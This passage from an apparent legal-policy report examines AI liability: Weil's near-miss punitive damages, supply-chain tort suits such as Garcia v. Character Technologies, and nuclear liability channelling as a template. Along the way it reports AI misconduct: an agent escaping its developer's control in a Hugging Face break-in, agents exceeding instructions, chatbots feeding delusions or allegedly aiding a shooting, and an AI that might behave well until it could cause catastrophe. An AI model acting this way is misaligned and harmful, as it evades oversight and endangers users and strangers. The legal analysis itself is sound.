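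These policies are large enough for a chatbot that invents a discount, but far too small for a catastrophe. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause $100 billion in direct damage. AIUC sells AI insurance and benefits from such concern, but even a loss a tenth as large would be 200 times its biggest policy. Insurers keep the limits low partly because thousands of customers may rely on the same model. If a warehouse burns down, premiums from other warehouses cover the loss, but a flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week.

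Small companies also have little reason to buy enough cover, even if someone offers it. Fully insuring the $1 billion fine-tuner against its $100 billion disaster would cost at least the expected harm, $100 million a year. Without insurance, the company's own expected loss is only $1 million a year, so 99 percent of the premium would protect the victims rather than its owners. Shavell predicted that companies in this position would often buy too little insurance or none.

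CSIS argues that insurance would make AI safer because insurers could require precautions as a condition of coverage. Shavell's analysis supports this only if insurers can see whether customers take those precautions. If they can't, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than one that could lose its own assets. CSIS reports that insurers do not know which models their customers run or how the customers supervise them. It also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and enforced their security requirements poorly. More insurance would help victims, but it would probably not prevent many accidents until insurers can check what precautions their customers take.

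### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to deter disasters too large for anyone to pay for. In an essay for Noema, he considers an AI system that kills a million people. Damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to prefer one million deaths to two million. Weil calls such dangers uninsurable risks.

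Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the money earlier, from companies that cause smaller accidents. If such an accident shows that the company was also running an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages for that risk on top of compensation, while the company can still pay. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the argument, identifies two obstacles in current American law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would apply strict liability to AI developers, as courts already do to people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite, and would allow punitive damages without proof of malice.

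Suppose a developer that could pay at most $100 billion releases a model with one chance in 10,000 of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, so ordinary liability ignores the other $990 million. Suppose also that the model has one chance in ten of causing a smaller accident first, with $50 million in damage, through the same weakness. The court in the smaller case would award

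$990 million ÷ 0.1 = $9.9 billion

in punitive damages, plus $50 million in compensation. Before releasing the model, the developer expects to pay a tenth of the $9.9 billion, which is the missing $990 million.

Now suppose the developer could halve the chances of both the disaster and the smaller accident by spending $300 million more on safety. Without punitive damages, this would save it $7.5 million, half of its combined expected losses of $10 million from the disaster and $5 million from the smaller accident. Punitive damages would raise the saving by $495 million, to $502.5 million, so the developer would do the work.

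### Objections to the proposal

American courts might not be allowed to make such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. The award in the example is 198 times the compensation. But in 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. However, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all of Weil's award would punish the defendant for endangering such people. A statute that imposed a fine payable to the state might avoid that rule, though the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

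The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the correct award would be $990 million, a tenth of the first figure, and AI experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten. Weil's defenders can reply that the current estimate is effectively zero and that a regulator would need the same numbers to decide how much safety to require. Those are good reasons to make the estimate, but they don't justify having a different jury make it in every case.

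The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard Weil's rule would be to apply. The case fit the rule fairly well, since the damage was modest, OpenAI could pay, and agents that escape their developer's control could do far worse. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for community defenses, and that OpenAI had not agreed. To set punitive damages, a court would have to decide how likely the same failure was to cause a catastrophe, but OpenAI says its ordinary product safeguards would have stopped the break-in.

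A possible objection to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* is that companies could prevent the small accidents and leave the large danger as it was. In the example, a filter that halved the chance of the smaller accident but did nothing about the disaster would save the developer $495 million in expected punitive damages. Weil accepts that this could happen and replies that punitive damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court that knew about the filter could also divide by the new chance of 5 percent, which would double the award to $19.8 billion and cancel the saving. Either solution requires the court to know a lot about the developer's safety work, and the developer would have billions of dollars at stake in keeping that work secret.

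The remedy fails if no smaller accident comes first, as Weil concedes in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI. This is a serious limitation because an AI system might behave well until it could succeed in causing a catastrophe. The smaller accident must also be fairly likely. If its chance were one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the award would have to be $990 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. In this example, the remedy needs a chance of at least about one in 100.

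Legal scholars disagree about how much these limits matter. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deserves the central role because it acts directly on the main problem. Weil's argument is better for dangers that first cause small accidents at rich companies, because a developer that expects to pay will look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. If a danger gives no warning, only a rule that applies before release can work.

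Weil's punitive damages would also do little about the start-up with $10 million, which could pay neither $9.9 billion nor $10 trillion. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil in February, listed a third part of the framework, which for this or a similar reason would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models gained more dangerous capabilities.

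## How far up the AI supply chain courts now reach

People harmed by a start-up with only $10 million will try to sue richer companies farther up the supply chain, and American courts can hear such claims without a new statute. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concluded that developers who take too few precautions already face significant legal risk. It also found that states might differ widely over who pays when someone misuses a model. Judges have let claims proceed against Google, for its part in another company's chatbot, and against a supplier of hiring software. However, none of the injury suits over chatbots appears to have reached a verdict.

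### What an injured stranger has to prove

The patients in the hospital example have no contract with any company above the hospital in the supply chain. To win damages from one of those companies, a patient has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless or its product was defective, and that an unbroken chain of causes links the carelessness or defect to the injury.

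A duty of care is usually easy to show for physical injuries because, according to an essay in Lawfare, a company owes one to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Duties to avoid emotional or reputational harm are narrower.

Claimants usually allege both carelessness and a defect. Liability for defective products is strict in principle, but when the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a safer design was practical, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

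An ordinary mistake by someone downstream rarely breaks the chain of causes, but a deliberate crime often does.

A company cannot escape liability simply because its AI did something unpredictable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In their view, companies ought to expect that agents may exceed their instructions, because incidents of this have been published.

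| Company in the hospital example | What the patients would try to show | Its best defense |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | It let orders through without a reasonable check | It reasonably trusted a product sold for this purpose |
| Start-up that built the dosing system | The system was defective, or nobody tested it on kidney patients | The hospital ignored the instructions |
| Model developer | The base model was defective, or the developer helped design the dosing system | It supplied a sound general-purpose component |
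| Cloud company | It knew of the danger and gave substantial help | It rented out standard machines |
| Chip maker | The same | It sold a standard part and had no control after delivery |

### The rules that protect suppliers

The model developer's defense in the table comes from the component-parts rule. A company that makes bolts is not liable for a badly designed crane unless the bolts were defective, or the company took a substantial part in fitting them into the design and this made the crane dangerous. A defect is harder to define in a general-purpose model than in a bolt. If the model gets kidney doses wrong in every product that uses it, the patients have a good argument that the model is defective. If the errors appear only after fine-tuning, the developer is probably not liable unless it helped with the fine-tuning.

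A supplier also need not warn a sophisticated buyer about a danger the buyer already understands, and can sometimes rely on that buyer to warn others. The California Supreme Court limited this defense in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), where a company had supplied raw asbestos to the manufacturer Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but the supplier lost because it had not shown that it actually and reasonably relied on Johns-Manville to warn people. The defense should be weak for AI developers, because they often know more than their customers about how their models fail. It also applies only to claims that a supplier failed to warn, so it would not excuse a defective model.

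Suppliers have a stronger defense when a criminal misuses their product. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected claims by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against makers of ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer used in the bomb, because the bombers' crime had broken the chain of causation. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks sue Boeing over its cockpit doors, reasoning that Boeing could have foreseen that a plane might crash if intruders got into the cockpit.

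AI developers are in a position more like Boeing's because they test whether their models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, and they publish the results. They would therefore struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. A victim would still have to show that a better safeguard would have stopped the attack, and the developer could reply that the attacker would have used another model.

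Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law probably does not cover a chatbot's own answers, though no court has settled the question. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, the company in the leading case, had tried several defenses but not Section 230.

Lower courts disagree about related uses of AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a 2024 ruling let X keep its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, but courts ruled against Meta, whose AI had allegedly helped write fraudulent advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court in one of the Meta cases later dismissed the investors' suit because federal securities law overrode their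 claims.

Section 230 still protects companies that merely host other people's products. In September 2026 a judge relied on it to dismiss, at least for now, a suit over fraudulent apps in Google's store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. A site that hosts open models might therefore have a defense that the models' developers lack.

The rule against recovering purely economic loss could matter most in a catastrophe. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of households out of the area. Courts fear that such claims would have no natural limit. If an AI agent disabled a payment network and 100,000 shops lost $20,000 each, the shops would ordinarily have no negligence claim against the developer for the $2 billion they lost.

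*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes an exception for models that behave much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This exception would help the shops if the agent had broken into the network, but perhaps not if it had crashed the network by mistake. A state may be able to bring other claims, such as the public nuisance claim in California's suit against OpenAI.

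### Garcia and the claims against Google

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that ran the app, its two founders and Google.

Google did not run the app but had many ties to the company. According to Garcia, the founders had developed an earlier language model, LaMDA, at Google, which refused to release it publicly over safety and fairness concerns. They left in 2021 to start the company. In 2023 Google began supplying it with cloud computing in return for a note convertible into shares. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model, and Google rehired the founders.

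In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of the claims go ahead. Judge Anne Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. She was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed.

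Conway accepted two theories against Google, one of which was that Google had supplied a component. It would not have been enough that the app used technology similar to what Google had already made public, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had contributed intellectual property. She also alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips, which Conway counted as evidence that Google took a substantial part in integrating the component into the app. In an earlier case, the same court had found that a company did not take a substantial part in integration merely by designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn.

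The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted its partner's wrongdoing. This requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, so carelessly missing the warning signs is not enough. Conway inferred that Google could have known the app was defective from its employees' research into the dangers of its models. Google relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) to dispute substantial help. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack because they had offered the attackers only the services they offered everyone. Conway distinguished the case because Google's services were open only to sophisticated customers and, according to Garcia, tailored to this customer's needs.

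The ruling is weaker than it may sound. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court could not yet consider whether Google or Character.AI had fixed the problems that Google's employees had identified. Evidence of fixes could have changed the outcome. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app.

*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle to settle this case and similar ones. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). If they complete the settlement, no court will decide who was right.

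The claims against Google seem to have come closer than any other reported injury case to reaching a compute provider. They depended on much more than computing power, so they do not suggest that AWS would be liable to the hospital's patients for renting standard machines to the start-up. A cloud company that owns part of a developer and builds data centers to the developer's specifications would find it harder to argue that its help was routine.

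### Strangers harmed by a chatbot's users

Unlike Sewell, Suzanne Adams was not a user of the chatbot. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's delusions and directed them at her. The estate claims that Microsoft, which Fortune (2025) describes as OpenAI's business partner, approved the release of a ChatGPT model in 2024 despite knowing that safety testing had been cut short. The claim therefore relies on Microsoft's alleged control over the product, not on its role as a cloud company.

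The suit is still pending. In February 2026, San Francisco County Superior Court grouped it with other suits against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) puts the number at twelve. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits in October.

Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to put that case aside for the state one, because he doubted the state case would resolve everything. Two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations. OpenAI may also have defenses against Soelberg's estate that it lacks against his mother's, since only he had agreed to its terms.

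Suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University concern criminal misuse more directly. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* that prosecutors believe ChatGPT told the accused gunman when and where he would find the most potential victims and what gun and ammunition to use. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. In August, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen of its affiliates, according to Sutton (2026) in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

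In one of the cases, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In *Garcia*, Judge Conway held that under Florida law a company owes a duty if it creates a foreseeable risk that it is in a position to control. That reasoning would help the victims if another judge followed it, but *Garcia* did not involve a crime against a stranger.

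A company that has received a specific warning cannot claim ignorance. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account as soon as it learned of the situation, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Unlike damages, such an order can prevent the harm, but only if someone knows of the danger in time.

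### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's hiring software

When an AI system misinforms a customer, the easiest company to sue is the one that deployed it. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him he could claim a discount after traveling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind American courts, but few would be likely to accept the airline's argument.

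*Mobley v. Workday* reached one step farther up the chain. Derek Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed its software the traditional job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants too.

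The Workday ruling is based on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, so it does not automatically apply to injury claims. But its reasoning would apply more naturally to a dosing system that sends orders straight to the pharmacy than to one that only offers advice. The ruling also gives suppliers a reason to leave the final decision to the customer's staff, at least on paper.

### The moral crumple zone

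Leaving the final decision to a person can also leave that person with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. An operator who had little control over the system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

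A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this description fairly well. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Federal investigators blamed the inattention of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but also faulted Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

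In the civil cases, by contrast, Garcia, the Adams estate and the Florida victims all sued large companies, and Mobley did not sue the recruiters or employers. People who want compensation have little reason to sue an individual who cannot pay it. If a pharmacist negligently approved a fatal dose at work, the hospital would normally have to pay the damages. Elish's idea therefore fits criminal charges and professional discipline better than lawsuits for money.

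OpenAI is fighting a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. The company argues that Raine's misuse of the chatbot caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). It also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). If a jury agreed, it would place the blame on the user.

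Blaming the person who used the AI is sometimes fair. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked the decisions up in minutes. A pharmacist who has to approve hundreds of AI recommendations an hour has much less control, and Reed and colleagues warn that people in that position may start approving whatever the system suggests.

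AI agents that act without approval make it harder to identify the responsible person. In August 2026, Techdirt reported a federal appeals court's ruling that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the main American hacking law. A company therefore can't blame the agent, but the person could be the user who set the task or someone at the company that runs the agent.

### Whether ordinary tort law is enough

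Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is the best foundation for AI liability because it is flexible enough to cover models with thousands of uses and takes their benefits into account. Product liability is narrower and may not apply when a developer uses a model internally, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. Weil prefers strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It?*, but Ramakrishnan would instead make carelessness easier to prove. If a model did something like an intentional crime, or was clearly less safe than people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

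The cases so far give this view some support, because they show that lawsuits can overcome some of the obstacles that contracts and company boundaries create. Garcia was able to sue the app's maker, its founders and Google together, and the judge could examine each defendant's role separately. Contracts between companies did not stop the Adams estate from suing, and a court order secured chat logs that an outsider could not otherwise have seen.

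But these cases had identifiable victims, and most had a written record of what the chatbot said. The sums were also small for companies the size of OpenAI or Google. Even a $50 million judgment would be a minor expense for them, whereas 10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each would cost $100 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the danger can arise during development, if a model escapes control or someone steals it, and that developers' practices are often opaque. Victims in such a case would have no chatbot conversation to use as evidence.

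Ramakrishnan accepts much of this and calls for regulation before models are released. He particularly worries that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. After *Garcia*, developers have a reason to hesitate, because Google's own research into the dangers of its models became the main evidence that it knew of those dangers.

Congress may also change the rules after a disaster. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage, and it soon extended similar protection to Boeing and others. It also created a public fund that paid about $7 billion to victims and their families, most of whom gave up their right to sue. AI developers that expect similar treatment have less reason to fear lawsuits.

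## Making one party liable: the nuclear model and its use for AI

Congress protected the nuclear industry in 1957, more than twenty years before the accident at Three Mile Island, whereas it protected the airlines only after September 11. Under the Price-Anderson Act and similar laws abroad, the operator of a nuclear plant and its insurers pay for an accident even if someone else caused it, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Together with compulsory insurance, channelling avoids many of the disputes that the hospital's patients would face over who was at fault and how much each party owes. Several authors want to adopt it for AI.

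### Why companies would not build reactors without a limit

Until 1954 only the US government could own a reactor. Congress then let private companies own them, and companies committed more than $150 million to five plants. Two years later, Time reported that none of these plants was under construction, mainly because the companies could not get liability insurance. A vice president of General Electric, which made reactors, called liability the "gravest problem" facing the business. A reactor maker could lose everything it owned because of an accident at a plant that someone else ran.

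Insurers had no past accidents from which to calculate a premium. A group of insurance executives studied the government's records in 1955 and concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. In 1956 insurers formed three pools that together offered about $60 million of liability cover per plant, four times as much as they had ever offered any other American industry. Utilities and reactor makers still thought this was too little. Consolidated Edison, which had said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not delay its New York reactor, now said it would build the reactor but not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem.

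The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large plants to buy $60 million of insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped liability for an accident at the total of $560 million. A congressional aide had suggested the $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion, not because of any estimate of the damage. A government study published in 1957 estimated the worst-case property damage at $7 billion, in which case victims would have received 8 cents for every dollar they lost.

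### Who pays after an American accident

Since then, the industry has taken over the government's share for large reactors. In 1975 Congress made every owner of a large reactor promise to contribute after an accident at any of the others. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, enough for contributions and insurance to exceed $560 million without federal money. The current amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

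| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 percent more | $0.8 billion |
| Above $16.3 billion | Congress decides whether to pay more, and from what source | Not fixed |

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. The insurers pay $500 million, and the reactor owners split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims might wait more than four years for the full amount. For the reactor that had the accident, the owner pays the same $100 million as for any other reactor, or 1 percent of the damage. By the reasoning of the hospital example, that is far too little to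 make the owner careful.

In 1977 a federal judge in North Carolina declared the liability limit unconstitutional, partly because the act "tends to encourage irresponsibility" about safety. The Supreme Court reversed that decision the next year in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the limit did not weaken the government's review of each plant before licensing it, and that the utility might suffer the largest losses in an accident.

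### Legal and economic channelling

Suppose a reactor leaks because of a defective valve. In a country that follows the Paris Convention of 1960, such as France, victims can claim only from the plant's operator, a rule known as legal channelling. The Vienna Convention of 1963 has the same basic rule. Vasquez Maignan (2024) explains that victims must prove the accident caused their losses but need not prove fault, and that ordinary tort law does not apply. The operator can generally recover money from the valve maker only if their contract allows it, but it can also recover from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

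American victims can still sue the valve maker, but the operator's insurance pays. The standard policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) covers the operator and "any other person or organization" legally responsible for the damage. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context* calls this economic channelling. The valve maker pays the victims nothing under either system, but an American court might establish what the maker did wrong.

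Congress made a small exception in 2007 by requiring American suppliers of nuclear equipment to fund the country's contribution to an international pool for accidents abroad. The Department of Energy was still working out each supplier's share in 2025.

European law provides less money than American law. According to Tran, the Paris system requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million jointly from a group of countries. The total of €1.5 billion is roughly a tenth of the American limit, although individual countries can require more.

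### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers soon began advancing money to families who had left the area, without waiting for proof of fault. They eventually paid about $71 million, made up of $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the insurers paid. This supports Burger's point that an operator has its own reasons to avoid an accident.

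People who sued over the Three Mile Island accident still had to prove that radiation had harmed them, even though liability was channelled to one party. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed the claims of about 2,000 people for lack of adequate evidence. Since 1966 the law has required operators to give up most of their defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that Three Mile Island, the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power, did not qualify. Channelling did not make the claims cheap to handle either, since expenses made up 41 percent of what the insurers paid.

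The accident also tested only the first layer, which was $160 million at the time. From 1957 to 2018, insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses over 243 alleged incidents, and no accident has required the owners' contributions. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of the economic damage that the most severe accidents would cause outside the plant, which ranged from about $6 billion to $56.8 billion, or three and a half times the current limit.

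### Fukushima

Japan puts no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to pay for the damage whether or not it had been careless. Japan required it to have only ¥120 billion of financial security for the site. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion. Compensation made up ¥9.2 trillion of that, about 77 times the required security.

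TEPCO could not pay the compensation itself, so the government created a public body in 2011 to fund it and took majority control of the company in 2012 for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO and other nuclear utilities are repaying the compensation money over decades, largely from customers' electricity bills. Unlimited liability therefore did not ensure that TEPCO could pay, and it had not led the company to protect the plant against a tsunami of that height. However, a cap would not necessarily have been better for victims. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public and calculates that the American liability limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

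Victims of the nuclear accident were better compensated than other victims of the same disaster. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* reports that the tsunami had about 300,000 victims. The two thirds who stayed in the region had received less than half the total awarded to nuclear evacuees. The association represents the nuclear industry, but the comparison does show the advantage of having one liable company backed by the state.

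The companies that supplied the reactors paid the victims nothing. General Electric designed the reactors and built some of them, and Toshiba and Hitachi supplied others. Thousands of people sued the three companies in Tokyo, but a court dismissed the case in 2016 because Japanese law makes only the operator liable. Others sued General Electric in the United States. In 2020 an American appeals court left that dispute to the Japanese courts, even though the victims could claim only from TEPCO there. Judge Keenan had similarly sent the Bhopal case to India.

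TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives over the accident, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about ¥13.3 trillion. Yamaguchi (2022) reports in *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* that the presiding judge said they "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility." The court thought they could have prevented the disaster if they had taken the available scientific data seriously. No individual could have paid that sum, so the ruling mattered mainly as a finding of fault.

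The Tokyo High Court overturned the Fukushima compensation ruling on June 6, 2025. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), the judges held that the tsunami was not foreseeable, despite a 2002 government earthquake assessment. A lawyer for the shareholders replied that, by this reasoning, nobody could be liable for neglecting safety, since earthquakes and tsunamis still cannot be predicted (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The shareholders said they would appeal.

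Japan's Supreme Court had confirmed the acquittal of two former executives that March, ending the only criminal trial over the accident, as AFP reports. In 2022 it had also ruled in four suits by victims that the government was not responsible, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, published by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. Channelling did much to solve the problem of compensation, since victims received large payments from a company that was liable regardless of fault, but it did little for people who wanted someone to accept blame.

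### India's experiment with supplier liability

India tried to keep suppliers responsible through a nuclear liability law that its parliament passed in August 2010, two months after the Bhopal convictions. Under the law, the operator would pay the victims of an accident but could then recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused it. According to The South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers*, the Bharatiya Janata Party, then in opposition, joined left-wing parties in resisting American suppliers' demands to weaken this right.

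No American company built a reactor in India while that law was in force. The law was an important reason, but high costs and the 2017 bankruptcy of Westinghouse, a likely supplier, also contributed.

The same party was in government when India reversed the policy. *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a new act, which received the president's assent on December 20, 2025, replaces the 2010 law and ends the state's monopoly on nuclear power. The act removes the operator's automatic claim against a supplier of defective equipment, though operators can still negotiate one. CSIS's *Back in Play* concludes that American companies can now compete for Indian contracts. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* objects that the act also bars civil courts from hearing matters assigned to the government and special claims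 bodies.

The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) puts the new cap for the largest plants at 30 billion rupees, about $330 million, twice the old one. The government covers further losses up to an overall limit of about $410 million. That limit is less than the $470 million Union Carbide paid in 1989, even before adjusting for inflation. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* notes that India can also draw on the international pool to which American suppliers are supposed to contribute.

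India's experience supports the suppliers' claim that they would stay out of a market where they faced liability. It does not show that they would have built safer equipment if they had entered, because no accident tested the 2010 law.

### Beck and the limits of insurance

Beck saw the insurers' reluctance as evidence about the safety of reactors. Engineers and politicians declared reactors safe, but insurers, who would lose money if that was wrong, refused to cover the full damage. Beck concluded that society loses control of a risk at the point where private insurance ends. Congressman Chet Holifield had made a similar argument in 1956, when he opposed the Price-Anderson bill and cited the insurers' refusal as a sign that the public would be taking a blind risk.

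The sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle disputed Beck's conclusion in 2004, after studying how insurers responded to September 11. They found that insurers keep covering catastrophes whose risk they cannot calculate by limiting their policies, charging more, sharing the risk and getting governments to bear some of it. In 2002, for example, Congress agreed to pay a large part of insured losses from future terrorist attacks.

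The nuclear record supports them on this point. Arceneaux and colleagues report that American insurers have covered reactors without interruption for more than 60 years, and without the market swings that affect nearly all other insurance. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) explains that insurers usually have to pool their resources across borders to provide enough cover.

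But private insurers are hardly more willing to cover reactors than they were in 1957. The original cover of $60 million was worth about $540 million in 2019 dollars, according to the inflation figures in Arceneaux and colleagues' report, so the $500 million available per site today is worth less, even though insurers now have decades of experience and have paid out very little. That $500 million would cover less than 1 percent of the cost of the worst accident in the plant owners' estimates, and the rest would depend on the other owners and Congress.

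Beck was therefore right that private insurance covers only a small part of the danger, but wrong to treat this as proof that nobody can control the danger. An insurer may refuse to cover a risk because it lacks the information or money, whether or not engineers can prevent an accident. The refusal is a good reason to require precautions and to decide in advance who will pay.

American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. Insurers are now introducing exclusions for AI, but no equivalent system exists to pay the victims.

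### Proposals to copy the model for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* describes civilian nuclear power as the closest industrial parallel to advanced AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) offers the most detailed plan for applying nuclear liability rules to AI. Under this plan, the developers of the most advanced models would be solely liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

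| Feature | American nuclear power | Trout's proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for payment | The operator, through its insurance and the industry's contributions | The model developer |
| What triggers the special rules | A release of radiation | A catastrophe or near miss, which the law would have to define |
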